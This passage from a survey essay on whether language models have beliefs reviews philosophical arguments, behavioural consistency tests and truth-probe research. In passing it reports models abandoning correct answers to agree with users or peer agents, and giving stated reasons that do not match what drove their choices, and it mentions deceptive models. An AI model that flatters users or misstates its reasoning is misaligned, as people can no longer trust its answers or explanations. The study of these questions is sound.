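- internal states carry information about it;
- those states influence what the system does;
- they take part in something like ordinary reasoning;
- their structure mirrors the structure of what they represent;
- a process of selection, such as evolution or training, produced them.

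They find good evidence that models meet all five, but they think belief also requires stable dispositions to act. They see some evidence of these in programs that break a coding task into parts, test the code and change the plan when a test fails. But users set these programs' goals, and a model's training and instructions can favour different behaviour.

They consider instability potentially the most serious threat to the idea that models have beliefs. A slightly different wording can make a model behave very differently. One possible answer is that each conversation creates a new agent with its own beliefs. The agent that told one user "Sydney" would then be different from the ones that told others "Canberra". This would explain the conflict, but we then couldn't combine answers from 20 conversations to measure one agent's belief.

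Another view is that the model has stable beliefs but doesn't always state them, perhaps to please the user. People do this too. But if we explain every inconsistent answer this way, no set of answers could show that the model lacks a belief. We would need some other evidence of what it believes.

Goldstein and Levinstein leave the question open, but suggest that researchers could help settle it by putting models in games with other players and varying the instructions. It would be evidence that a model has beliefs if its plans held up under these changes, and evidence against if they did not.

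### Chalmers's generalised attitudes

In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) proposes a way to study models without first deciding whether they have minds. A propositional attitude is a state such as believing, wanting or supposing something to be the case. Chalmers extends the idea to "generalised" propositional attitudes, which don't require a mind. Even a thermostat can have them, since it represents the temperature as 60 degrees and aims for 70.

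Chalmers's long-term goal is a "thought log", a record of the most important attitudes in an AI system over time. For a chess program, it might record the goal of winning, an 80% confidence that a certain queen move will win and the goal of making that move. Davidson wanted to work out a subject's beliefs and desires from behaviour alone. Chalmers would also use a model's weights, activations, history and surroundings.

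Those surroundings matter on causal accounts of reference. Suppose an identical model had learned from people who used "Canberra" for a different city. Its activations could be the same as our model's, but its belief would be about the other city. Chalmers suggests including such facts in the interpretation when we know them. Otherwise we could describe the attitude more cautiously, as about whatever city people around here call Canberra.

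Chalmers also responds to the objection that models are too unreliable to have beliefs. If a model keeps giving the same wrong answer, that suggests a false belief. A model whose answer depends on the wording may have no stable belief on that question but still have beliefs on others. So unlike the sceptics, Chalmers can treat the 20 rewordings as evidence about one belief at a time. There would be reason to deny a model even generalised attitudes if its actions showed no connection with any goals and representations we could assign to it.

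Under this proposal, a complete thought log could contain the entry "Canberra is the capital of Australia" and still leave open whether the model believes it in the sense that knowledge requires. A thermostat, for example, can correctly represent the temperature without knowing, at least in the ordinary sense, that it is cold. Chalmers thinks there are several notions of belief, and that disputes over which is the real one are partly about words.

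### The argument from answering questions

Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, think that models have beliefs in the ordinary sense, and that we can tell by using them. *The Philosophy of Language Models* summarises their argument, which runs roughly as follows:

1. When someone asks ChatGPT for the capital of France, it answers the question.
2. Answering a question is an act that makes sense only if whoever performs it has beliefs and intentions.
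3. So ChatGPT has beliefs and intentions.

*Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026) quotes the conclusion that ChatGPT is "a full-blown linguistic and cognitive agent", which can know things as well as believe them. Those who hold this view also argue that models have evidence that justifies their beliefs. If they are right, models face no special difficulty in meeting the usual requirements for knowledge.

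A sceptic may object that a model only appears to answer questions, as an automated phone line does when it reads out your bank balance. Cappelen and Dever deny that people are speaking loosely or pretending when they say that ChatGPT answered them. Like Millière and Buckner, they also reject the inference from "a model predicts words" to "it does nothing else". The same inference would fail for a hundred-dollar bill, which is dyed linen and cotton but is still worth a hundred dollars. These arguments leave open whether a model does answer questions, which the sceptic disputes.

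Sceptics often argue that belief requires something models lack, such as a body or contact with the world. Cappelen and Dever sometimes reply that, since the model has beliefs, either it has the missing thing or belief doesn't require it. This reply is only as strong as their confidence that the model has beliefs. An experiment can show that a model has no body, but not which of the two arguments to accept.

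They also reject two kinds of evidence that researchers might use against them. They consider it a fallacy to treat poor performance as evidence that a system has no mind, since children make things up and give irrelevant answers but obviously have minds. And they argue that studying a model's internal mechanisms can't help us discover its mental states. So they wouldn't accept the three wrong answers about Canberra or a low probe score as evidence against their view.

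Cappelen and Dever's argument is more vulnerable to evidence that people are bad at judging whether a machine understands them. In 1966 the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum published ELIZA, a program that used simple rules to turn users' statements into questions. Some users talked to it as if it understood them. Cappelen and Dever could correctly reply that a longer or more varied conversation would have revealed ELIZA's limits, and that current chatbots do much better in such conversations. But this reply makes the case for belief depend on how a system behaves across many conversations, which a user who has asked only for the capital of France hasn't seen.

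## Whether a model's behaviour shows stable beliefs

Animals and young children can't explain how they arrived at an answer, so psychologists who study them have learned to be wary of successes as well as failures. In the early 1900s, a horse called Hans seemed to solve arithmetic problems by tapping his hoof. As *Do Owners Have a Clever Hans Effect on Dogs?* recounts, the psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that Hans was reacting to slight movements, such as a jerk of the head, that his questioners didn't know they were making. Researchers have since built apparatus that keeps the experimenter away from the animal. But Beran (2012), in *Did You Ever Hear the One About the Horse that Could Count?*, complains that he still reviews studies in which the experimenter sets out the choices and then watches the animal choose.

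A question can also suggest its own answer. A model that says yes to "Isn't Canberra the capital of Australia?" may simply tend to agree with its users.

Failing a test can also be misleading. In one common test, a child hears about a girl who watches someone move her toy from a box to a cupboard, then leaves the room and comes back. From about the age of four, many children wrongly say that she will look in the box, although they can correctly predict what someone with a false belief will do. They may not understand belief and rely on a rule of thumb about who can see what, or they may understand it well and suspect a trick because the question is so obvious. Schidelko and Rakoczy (2025), in *Why Do Children From Age 4 Fail True Belief Tasks?*, tested 165 children aged four to seven on modified versions of the task. The children now passed, even in versions where the rule of thumb should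 have given them the wrong answer, so the original test had caused their earlier failures.

### Performance and competence

*Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) defines performance as how closely a system's behaviour matches a standard of success on a task. Competence is the system's computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. A tourist who reads a Hungarian sentence aloud from a card can perform well without being competent in Hungarian, and laryngitis can stop a competent speaker from performing.

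A model that passes a test may not have the competence the test is meant to measure, because it could have passed in another way. *Representation in large language models* (2025) gives the example of BERT, a language model from 2018, which was tested on whether it could judge if one sentence follows from another. BERT relied partly on a shortcut, which was to answer yes if the second sentence reused words from the first. This shortcut would wrongly conclude that "the chef resigned" follows from "the mayor who met the chef resigned".

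The opposite error is to conclude that a model lacks a competence when something else made the test hard. For example, researchers can test a model's grammar by asking whether "every child has studied" or "every child have studied" is better English, or by comparing the probabilities it assigns to the two sentences. Models often do better on the second test, because a model can follow a rule of grammar without being good at answering questions about it. In another case that Millière and Rathkopf describe, people did better than models on sentences with several nested clauses, but only the people had received instructions and practice. When a later researcher put a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as people or better.

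Limits on computation can also hide a competence. Many models solve harder problems when they can write out intermediate steps, so a researcher who allowed our imaginary model only one word to answer the question about the tourist in Sydney may have caused the mistake. Two processes in the network may also interfere with each other. For example, a strong association between Australia and Sydney could disrupt an inference that the model can otherwise make.

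Not everyone thinks the distinction applies to language models. People struggle with sentences such as "the rat the cat the dog chased bit died", which linguists usually attribute to limited working memory rather than ignorance of grammar. *Large Language Models as Proxies for Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition* (2025) argues that nothing in the design of current models suggests that more time or memory would change how they handle such sentences. That may be right about grammar, but extra computation does change some other answers. Millière and Rathkopf describe an experimental model that had to decide which were too big, some jars or the glow sticks that someone wanted to put in them. It favoured the jars after a few rounds of internal processing and the glow sticks after more.

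A defender of models could abuse the distinction by blaming every failure on the test. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) argues that a failure shows that a model lacks a capacity only if no equally good explanation allows for the model having it. But an explanation is good only if it can pass a test of its own, as the one about suspicious children did. If the model made the mistake about the tourist because it lacked room to reason, it should get the question right when it has room.

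### Filling blanks and rewording questions

Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2019) ran one of the earliest tests of models' factual knowledge in *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?*. A model needed only to fill the blank in "Dante was born in ___" to count as knowing where Dante was born. They wrote one sentence for each type of fact, and because another wording might have worked better, they considered the score a lower bound on what the model knew.

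The score could also be too high, because a model can fill a blank correctly for a bad reason. *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models* (2019) checks for this by adding a negation to the sentence or by putting a misleading word in front of it, as in "Talk? Birds can ___". Models of the time tended to produce both a fact and its negation, which suggests that they were often responding to the words "birds" and "can" more than to the sentence's meaning.

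Two years later, Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models*, tested whether models gave the same answer across rewordings. They wrote 328 sentence patterns for 38 types of fact, such as "*Homeland* premiered on ___" and "*Homeland* originally aired on ___". These are the results for the large version of BERT:

| Measure | Result |
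|---|---|
| Right on the original wording | 48.1% |
| Right on at least one wording | 65.7% |
| Right on every wording | 29.5% |
| Pairs of wordings that got the same answer | 61.1% |

The same answers from BERT support different estimates of how many of these facts it knew. The estimate is about two thirds if one correct answer per fact is enough to show knowledge, and less than a third if BERT must answer correctly on every wording.

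Elazar and colleagues also scored a trivial program that always gave the most common answer for each type of fact. It was perfectly consistent and got 23.1% right. Consistency across rewordings is therefore weak evidence of belief unless the answers also vary with the facts. For example, a model that gives "Canberra" as the capital of Australia 19 times out of 20 should give a different answer for New Zealand.

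Chatbots handle simple rewordings far better than BERT, which is now of historical interest. But more recent experiments have found that even a model that always gives the same answer to a question can easily abandon that answer.

### What follows from a fact, and what puts pressure on it

Someone who believes that Canberra is the capital of Australia, and knows where Canberra is, should also reject "Australia's capital is on the coast". *Do Language Models Have Beliefs?* (2021) measured whether models accepted what followed from their answers and whether those answers stayed consistent when questions were reworded. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of Confidence?*, extended this approach to a wider range of related facts and tested whether this measure predicts how well an answer holds up.

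They collected 2,000 facts that don't change over time and wrote an average of about eight "neighbour" questions for each, all about the correct answer. For a question whose answer is Canberra, these might include whether Canberra is inland. They put each question to the model repeatedly and combined the results in a score:

score = P(target) × (P₁ × P₂ × … × Pₘ)^(1/m)

Here P(target) is how often the model gets the original question right, and P₁ to Pₘ are how often it gets each of the m neighbour questions right. The second part of the formula is a geometric mean, which drops sharply if the model almost always gets any one question wrong. Suppose our imaginary model is right about Canberra 95% of the time, always right on seven neighbour questions and right one time in ten on the other three. Its score is 0.48, although the ordinary average over the neighbours is 0.73. A model that was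 equally accurate about Canberra but guessed at random on ten yes-or-no neighbours would get almost the same score. So a low score can mean either that a model has firm false beliefs about related matters or that it has no firm beliefs about them.

In a pilot study, Xu and colleagues took 995 questions that one version of Alibaba's Qwen3 model had answered correctly 30 times out of 30. They showed the model a conversation in which other AI agents all gave the same wrong answer, and its accuracy fell from 100% to 33.8%. For example, the model had consistently named Marcelo Viana as the Brazilian vice-president of the International Mathematical Union in 2012, but it switched to Jacob Palis when its supposed peers all gave that answer.

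The main experiment used four models and compared the facts with the highest and lowest neighbour scores. Each model had always answered these facts correctly on its own. Under pressure from other agents, accuracy fell by 11% to 19% on the top 35% of facts and by 23% to 29% on the bottom 35%. The neighbour score therefore provides information that repeating a question doesn't. However, high-scoring facts also tended to be better known and easier, so familiarity may explain part of the difference. The size of the drop also depends heavily on the set-up. In one later test, the same Qwen3 model still got 62% of the low-scoring facts and 81% of the high-scoring ones right when its peers were unanimously wrong.

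A changed answer doesn't always mean that the model had no belief. If six colleagues told you that Palis held the post, you might reasonably change your mind, since other people's word is evidence. Schwitzgebel's account of belief allows for this, because it requires a belief to last only until new evidence arrives. You might also agree with your colleagues aloud while privately disagreeing. When the researchers asked Qwen3 to reconsider its answers, the drop on low-scoring facts shrank from 28.8% to 16.0%, so the model evidently still had some of the information it needed.

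Dies and colleagues also test whether a belief holds up alongside other statements, but they use the other statements in the test that the model itself doesn't reject. They suppose each of these in turn to be true, and define the belief's stability as the fraction of them that leave support for the belief above a threshold. If support for "Canberra is the capital of Australia" stays above the threshold for 170 of 200 such statements, its stability is 0.85. They estimated support from internal activity in 12 models, and the average stability was typically 0.88 for the locations of cities, 0.74 for the meanings of words and 0.71 for the uses of medicines.

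To test whether stability is reflected in behaviour, the researchers paired beliefs that had similar support but different stability. Each model judged the statements true or false and then faced three challenges from a user who disagreed. In each of the three subject areas, the probability of the first answer moved more for the less stable beliefs in 10 of the 12 models, or 83.3% of the 36 combinations of model and subject area. The differences were small, typically between one and three percentage points per challenge, and in 24 combinations the 95% confidence interval included zero. The measure also counts movement in either direction, so a model that became more certain when challenged would appear less stable. This is modest evidence that stability matters for behaviour, and much weaker than the 83.3% figure suggests.

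### Acting on a belief

Beliefs are supposed to guide action as well as speech. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, test whether one degree of belief can explain many different decisions. They gave nine models 500 cases in each of three areas:

- deciding whether a patient should have a test for chronic kidney disease;
- judging whether a player in Werewolf, a game of hidden roles, is secretly a werewolf;
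- forecasting which of two conditions in a social science experiment would produce the higher result.

The model gave 16 responses for each case, of which three were probability estimates and 13 were decisions. Many of the decisions were the same choice in different words. One prompt offered a bet that gains nine points if the patient has kidney disease and loses one point otherwise. The bet is worth taking if the probability of disease is above 10%, since at 10% the expected gain (9 × 0.1) equals the expected loss (1 × 0.9). Another prompt instructed the model to recommend the test if the probability was at least 10%, and a third described missing a case as nine times as bad as testing a healthy patient.

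Smolin and Wilder then fitted a statistical model in which a single hidden number for each case, between 0 and 1, influences all 16 responses. If the language model acts on a belief about the patient, an observer should be able to infer that number from some responses and use it to predict the others. For the most capable language models, the predictions ranked two cases in the right order between 80% and 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The predictions still worked when the researchers fitted the statistical model in two areas and applied it to the third. Weaker language models were less predictable, and they often accepted a bet only at a higher probability than the one at which they followed an equivalent rule. This difference was largely absent in the strongest models.

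An interpretationist could take these results as good evidence that the models have beliefs. Others may want more, because a hospital computer could pass the kidney test perfectly by working out a patient's risk from their age and blood pressure and applying each rule to the result. Few people would say that such a computer believes anything about the patient. Unlike that computer, the language models also passed in a game of deception and in social science, so a purpose-built formula is a poor comparison. Smolin and Wilder acknowledge that a sceptic could accept all their findings and still deny that models have beliefs.

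A model's belief may belong partly to a single conversation. In one experiment, two models wrote five separate pieces of reasoning about each of 30 cases per area, and gave a probability five times after each piece. About half of the variation in the answers to a case depended on which piece of reasoning came before them. A researcher who pools answers from many conversations may therefore be averaging over several beliefs.

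*Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (Freedman and Toni, 2026) compares what models choose with the reasons they give. Four small models, each with and without extended reasoning, chose between two drugs, two policies or two pieces of software. Each option had four attributes that could be low, medium or high. For example, one drug might be more effective and the other safer. The model picked an option and named the attribute that mattered most. The researchers estimated each attribute's weight in the model's choices from 400 such problems per subject, then used these weights to predict its choices in 100 new problems.

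The predictions were right 80.4% of the time, but the models named the attribute with the highest estimated influence in only 61.0% of cases. Mismatches were more common when two attributes had nearly equal influence (42%) than when one clearly dominated (11%). The models almost never named an irrelevant attribute, such as the symmetry of a drug's packaging, so they weren't choosing at random.

Freedman and Toni tested whether a model's behaviour or its own explanation better identified what its choice depended on. They took 314 cases in which the two disagreed and removed information from the prompt. Removing the attribute they had inferred from behaviour changed the choice 59.2% of the time, compared with 36.0% for the attribute the model had named, so behaviour was the better guide. They conclude that models have at most a weak kind of belief, tied to the decision at hand. Even that may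 be too strong, because giving more weight to safety than to durability could be a preference instead of a belief. It would be closer to a belief if the model took safety to have a bigger effect on patients' health, the goal set in the prompt.

### Why the verdicts differ

The four studies vary different things and want different things to stay the same.

| Study | What the researchers vary | What should stay the same |
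|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | What other agents or documents say | A correct answer |
| Dies and colleagues | What else the model supposes, and whether a user disagrees | Support for a statement |
| Smolin and Wilder | The form of the question or decision | A degree of belief |
| Freedman and Toni | The attributes of the options | The weight of each attribute, and its match with the stated reason |

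Smolin and Wilder give the model the same information about a case every time, whereas Xu and colleagues add misleading information. A model whose beliefs are coherent but easy to overturn could do well on the first test and badly on the second. For example, it might give a very high probability that Canberra is the capital of Australia, accept every bet worth taking at that probability, and then switch to Sydney after six other agents choose it.

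The studies also differ in how they treat individual errors. Smolin and Wilder's measure can be high even if some decisions are odd, because it describes a pattern over many cases. Xu and colleagues follow particular answers and count each one that changes.

The choice of models may also matter. Smolin and Wilder got their strongest results from models such as GPT-5.6 Terra, released by OpenAI in 2026, while the other three studies used smaller or older ones. But size alone doesn't seem to explain much. Xu and colleagues compared versions of one model ranging from 1.5 to 72 billion parameters and found no clear change in the gap between high-scoring and low-scoring facts. Dies and colleagues found no consistent link between size and stability.

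### How much inconsistency a belief can survive

Belief does not require perfect consistency, since people have beliefs without being perfectly consistent. They choose differently when the same bet is worded differently, and they forget what they said earlier the same day. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) uses the philosopher Cameron Buckner's term "anthropofabulation" for judging other systems against an inflated picture of human abilities. An example would be demanding near-perfect scores from a model while excusing people's mistakes as slips. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) also warns against standards that people would not meet.

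But some of the inconsistencies found in models are rare in people. Elazar and colleagues point out that people rarely contradict themselves the way BERT did. It named one television network when the question used "premiered" and another when it used "originally aired". A fair comparison would give people and models the same questions under the same conditions. Dies and colleagues found that no more than 0.21% of the pairs of statements they checked obeyed the rules of probability exactly, though the probabilities typically needed to change by only 1.5 to 6 percentage points to obey them. Without human results on the same task, it is hard to say whether that is bad.

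I doubt that any single percentage could mark where belief begins, partly because errors differ. If the model that misplaced the tourist in Sydney also answers that a tourist in central Lyon is in the capital of France, it probably has trouble with the inference or the wording, and its belief about Canberra may be intact. If it gets Lyon right and makes the mistake only about Sydney, a rival belief about Australia is more likely. Three errors that all favour Sydney should therefore count for more against the belief about Canberra than three unrelated ones. Errors that disappear when the model has time to reason should count for less, unless its users will never give it that time.

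### From behaviour towards knowledge

Asking a model the same question in different words mainly helps show whether its answer reflects a stable disposition. Adding other agents' opinions to the prompt makes the test situations more realistic, since models now often work alongside other models. Related questions, and decisions that depend on the answer, help show whether the disposition is a belief. That inference still needs a bridge principle linking dispositions to beliefs, and anyone who thinks belief requires an internal representation would also want to look inside the model.

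None of this evidence shows that a model's beliefs are true. Smolin and Wilder's method could find an equally clear belief in a model that misidentified every werewolf.

Behavioural tests could reveal something about how a model arrives at an answer, but only if they include the right questions. The model with the false rule about national universities could pass both the rewordings and the neighbour test, since the neighbour questions are all about Canberra. To expose the rule, a researcher would have to ask about a country whose national university is outside the capital.

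## Whether probes of internal activity reveal what a model believes

Researchers usually look for beliefs inside a model by training a truth probe, which uses only the model's activations to estimate whether a statement is true.

### How a truth probe works

To build a truth probe, researchers label hundreds or thousands of statements as true or false and run them through the model. They keep the activations from one layer, usually at the last token, because only that position can carry information about the whole statement. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, use a standard linear probe:

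score = σ(w · (h − μ)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here h is the list of activations for the statement, μ is the average of these lists over the training statements, and w is a list of weights. The dot means multiplying each weight by the matching number and adding up the results. The function σ turns the sum into a score between 0 and 1. Training adjusts w until true statements score close to 1 and false ones close to 0.

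Real models have thousands of activations per layer, but suppose there were only two, with μ = (3, 2) and w = (2, −1). If "Canberra is the capital of Australia" produces the activations (4.5, 2.4), it differs from the average by (1.5, 0.4). The weighted sum is 2 × 1.5 − 1 × 0.4 = 2.6, and σ(2.6) is 0.93, the score in our running example. If "Sydney is the capital of Australia" produces (2, 2.5), the sum is −2.5 and the score is 0.08.

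On a graph, w is an arrow, which researchers call a truth direction. Moving a point along the arrow raises its score, while moving it at right angles to the arrow leaves the score unchanged.

Researchers often report a probe's AUC, which is the probability that it scores a random true statement above a random false one. Random scoring gives an AUC of 0.5, ranking every true statement above every false one gives 1, and the reverse ranking gives 0.

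The score of 0.93 isn't necessarily the model's own degree of belief. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, imagine someone who forecasts stock prices using only tips from an uncle who is always wrong, by predicting the opposite of whatever he says. The forecasts depend entirely on the uncle's opinions, but they aren't his opinions. Similarly, a probe learns to use the activations in whatever way best matches the researchers' labels.

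### Searching without labels

In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) wanted a method that needs no labels, since people can't label answers they can't check. They relied on the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true.

They turned each yes-no question into a pair of texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". To stop the probe from simply detecting the last word, they subtracted the average activations of all the "yes" texts from each "yes" text, and did the same for the "no" texts. They then searched for weights that minimise this loss, averaged over all pairs:

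loss = (p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

Here p⁺ is the probe's score for the "yes" text and p⁻ its score for the "no" text. The first term is zero when the two scores add up to one. The second term stops the probe from giving everything a score of 0.5. For example, scores of 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while two scores of 0.5 give 0 + 0.25 = 0.25. Swapping the scores doesn't change the loss, so the method finds a direction without determining which end means "true". For their evaluation, Burns and colleagues chose whichever end gave the higher accuracy.

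The probe was right 71.2% of the time on average, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers after a correction for bias towards one answer. A probe trained with labels reached 83.7%. The researchers showed one model, UnifiedQA, a series of wrongly answered questions before each new question. The accuracy of its answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, but the probe's accuracy rose slightly, from 82.1% to 83.8%. The misleading examples seemed to have changed the model's answers but not its beliefs.

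### What else a probe could find

The central problem for both methods is that other properties often coincide with truth. Levinstein and Herrmann list several, including being true and commonly believed, being accepted by scientists, and being believed by some particular person. Researchers can only label statements they are sure about, and most of those are also in textbooks and widely accepted. A probe that detected what people are likely to write would do well on such statements, and the model is likely to compute this because pretraining rewards predicting text. But the probe might give a high score to a popular mistake that the model doesn't believe.

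Levinstein and Herrmann tested an earlier kind of labelled probe on LLaMA 30B, which Meta released in 2023. The probes correctly classified 81% to 83% of statements in a set about scientific facts that the researchers left out of training. On negated versions, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", accuracy was 37% to 41%, which is worse than guessing. Accuracy rose only to between 53% and 60% when training included the original facts and some negated statements about companies. The probes had apparently learned something that matches truth only in sentences without negation.

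The unlabelled method did no better on pairs of simple statements and their negations, with an accuracy of 50% to 57%. At the last layer, its average score was 0.97 for ordinary sentences and 0.04 for negated ones. So it had learned to detect negation, despite the step meant to prevent this.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that a probe can reach zero loss by tracking any yes-or-no feature of a question instead of truth. For example, a probe could score the "yes" text 1 and the "no" text 0 if the question mentions a cat, and do the reverse if it doesn't. The two scores always add up to one and the lower is always zero, so the loss is zero.

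The proof shows only that such probes are possible, so the researchers also ran experiments to see whether training would find them. They gave film reviews to Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model from DeepMind, and asked whether each review was positive. When they added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt, the probe's accuracy on the reviews fell to chance, and in many training runs it sorted the prompts perfectly by the added word. In another experiment, each prompt included either "Alice thinks it is positive" or "Alice thinks it is negative", and the probe learned to identify Alice's opinion.

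The activations still contained information about the reviews, but it was less prominent than Alice's opinion. This shows that the method can pick up the opinion of someone in the text instead of the model's. Chinchilla may still have had a view of its own.

### Four conditions for a belief

*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) sets four conditions, all matters of degree, that an internal representation should meet to count as belief-like.

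| Condition | Requirement | A possible test |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The probe's verdicts are mostly right where the model should have true beliefs | Check the verdicts against settled facts |
| Coherence | The verdicts roughly obey logic and don't depend on wording | Compare "Paris is in France and Proust was French" with the same claims in reverse order |
| Uniformity | The same way of reading the activations works across subjects | Train a probe on cities and test it on the sizes of numbers |
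| Use | The model relies on the representation to decide what to output | Change the representation and see whether the model's answers get worse |

The conditions make up for one another's weaknesses. Researchers can test coherence even on questions nobody can answer, such as whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even or odd, because the two probabilities should add up to one. But coherence alone can't isolate truth, as the experiments with Alice show.

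Uniformity across subjects is partly for researchers' benefit, because it lets them apply a probe to subjects for which they have no labels. Herrmann and Levinstein accept that a model could track truth differently for each subject. In that case, they would say the model has beliefs in some sense but no single representation of them.

The uncle's case fails the use condition because he buys stocks based on his own forecasts, not his relative's. Millière and Buckner similarly argue that probes can show that information is present in a model but not that the model relies on it. In an example they describe, researchers tested for use by erasing information about singular and plural from a model's activations, and the model got worse at matching verbs to their subjects. Use is harder to test when the information is a belief, because what a system does with a belief depends on its goals. An honest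 model and a deceptive one would both benefit from knowing the truth, but they would say different things.

### Whether belief should require accuracy

Herrmann and Levinstein include accuracy among their conditions for belief, even though people can believe falsehoods. They argue on practical grounds that attributing beliefs to models is worthwhile because it helps explain the models' success, and that true beliefs explain success better than false ones. They also appeal to Davidson's view that interpreters must start by assuming that a subject is right about most obvious things. Someone learning an unknown language, for example, would start with remarks about the rain outside rather than monetary policy.

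They considered requiring reasonable beliefs instead of true ones, since a model trained on false text could have reasonable but false beliefs. They decided against it because reasonableness is much harder to test. They see true beliefs as a starting point and want to extend the method to false ones later.

But the most accurate probe may not be the one that best reads a model's beliefs. Suppose a model is right about the capitals of 98 countries and wrong about those of two others. A probe that read its beliefs perfectly would be 98% accurate. A second probe might use other information in the activations to correct both mistakes and score 100%. Researchers selecting for accuracy would choose the second probe, although it misreads two of the model's beliefs. The error would be larger on subjects where the model has many false beliefs, which are often the ones where people most need to know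 what it believes.

If researchers use truth to identify a model's beliefs, their finding that those beliefs are mostly true is not independent evidence that the model is well informed.

Park, Pyun and Jo (2025), in *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions*, trained two probes on the same activations, one to predict the correct answer and the other to predict the answer the model chooses. The two probes often disagree. They call the first a "knowledge probe" and treat its correct predictions as knowledge the model has. But if a model's choices express its beliefs, the second probe comes closer to reading those beliefs.

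A partial solution is to train a probe on facts that the model clearly has right and then apply it to other subjects, where it can detect false beliefs. This works only if the model represents truth in the same way for those subjects as for the training facts.

### How far truth directions generalise

*The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2025) reported that probes often failed on tasks they weren't trained on. The probes predicted whether a model's own answer was correct, and the directions for different tasks were at right angles. In the example with two activations, a probe for one task would then miss the differences that matter in another. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that probes carried over better to simple logical variations of statements than to general question-answering tests.

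Some of these differences depend on which layer researchers probe. Poulis and colleagues trained probes at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Probes trained on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" separated true statements of that kind from false ones almost perfectly from layer 4 onwards. Between layers 4 and 10, however, they got negated statements almost entirely backwards, with an AUC near 0. In the middle layers, they handled both kinds well. This may explain some earlier failures with negation, but probably not all, since Levinstein and Herrmann used late layers of an older model.

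Probes had trouble with harder statements even at the better layers. One task used statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by five cities. A probe trained on this task had an AUC of 0.82, but one trained on a similar task with two cities reached only 0.57. True and false sums with two or three operations were also hard to separate. The model may not work out (37 + 15) / (12 − 8) while reading it, in which case it has no belief about the result for a probe to find. Poulis and colleagues didn't compare the probes with the models' answers, so their results can't rule this out.

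Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* that a model can have a general truth direction even if probes transfer poorly between subjects. They tested probes on definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics, mainly in Llama-3.3-70B. Probes trained on one subject worked well on the others, but they failed to detect cases where the model had switched its answer to agree with a user who claimed expertise (AUC of about 0.55). A probe trained on all the data worked on everything, so the model had a general direction as well as directions specific to one subject.

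The failure on switched answers is hard to interpret. Ying and colleagues count these answers as lies because the model answered differently when the prompt didn't include the user's opinion. But as with the answers that changed under pressure from other agents, the model may sometimes have had a reason to change its belief.

They also found that pushing activations along a subject-specific direction made the model favour correct answers, but pushing along the general direction made it slightly worse. The model may therefore not use the most uniform direction. If so, no single direction would best meet all of Herrmann and Levinstein's conditions for belief.

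Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, tested whether the representations are fragile or only the probes. They altered statements by adding typos, changing the word order, negating them or translating them. They then trained new probes on the altered statements, so a probe couldn't fail just because it had been trained on a different kind of text. In one model, the probes' AUC was at least 0.96 on the original simple statements and fell as the text became less like ordinary writing. Performance also declined on questions the model had answered correctly in their usual form. People also make more mistakes with garbled text, so some decline is compatible with belief, but a large drop after a harmless change of wording counts against coherence.

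Better probes may help show what a model believes. In *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025) tested 16 models and found that probes with only two classes, true and false, partly relied on misleading correlations. One of their probes with more classes generalised better.

### Whether playing a role changes the score

Truth probes also bear on the suggestion that a chatbot only plays characters. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) had Llama 3.3 70B play 15 historical characters, including Darwin. They then applied truth probes to false claims that the character would have accepted, such as that light travels through an invisible aether.

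After training on 300 examples of a character's speech, the model gave in-character answers to questions about its identity 98% of the time. But probe scores for the character's false beliefs rose by only 0.05, on a scale where false statements average 0 and true ones average 1. The model defended these claims only 14% of the time when challenged. More extensive character training raised the scores by 0.12, and the model then defended 62% of the claims.

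This is some evidence that a role can change a model's output without much changing what it internally treats as true. But the researchers acknowledge that their probes may track how likely a statement is to appear in text. The claim that the aether exists rarely appears in modern texts, so a probe that tracks likelihood could also give steady scores. Even if the probes track truth, the stable view might belong to the helpful assistant that the model usually plays.

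### Facts a model encodes but doesn't state

In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) asked whether models encode more facts than they express. They used a measure, K, that applies equally to outputs and activations. For each question, they collected right and wrong answers and paired each right answer with each wrong one. K is the share of pairs in which a scoring method ranks the right answer higher.

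An external scoring method uses only the probabilities that the model assigns to words, such as how likely it is to write an answer or to reply "True" when asked whether the answer is correct. An internal method can also use the model's activations, and the researchers applied a linear probe to these. They say a model has hidden knowledge if an internal method beats every external one by a statistically significant margin.

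One question was which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus that shares part of its name with a BMW engine. There were two right answers ("Volvo" and "Volvo Buses") and four wrong ones, which makes eight pairs. These are the results for Gemma 2 9B, a model from Google:

| Scoring method | Pairs ranked correctly | K |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of writing the answer | 3 of 8 | 0.375 |
| Probability of replying "True" | 5 of 8 | 0.625 |
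| Probe | 8 of 8 | 1 |

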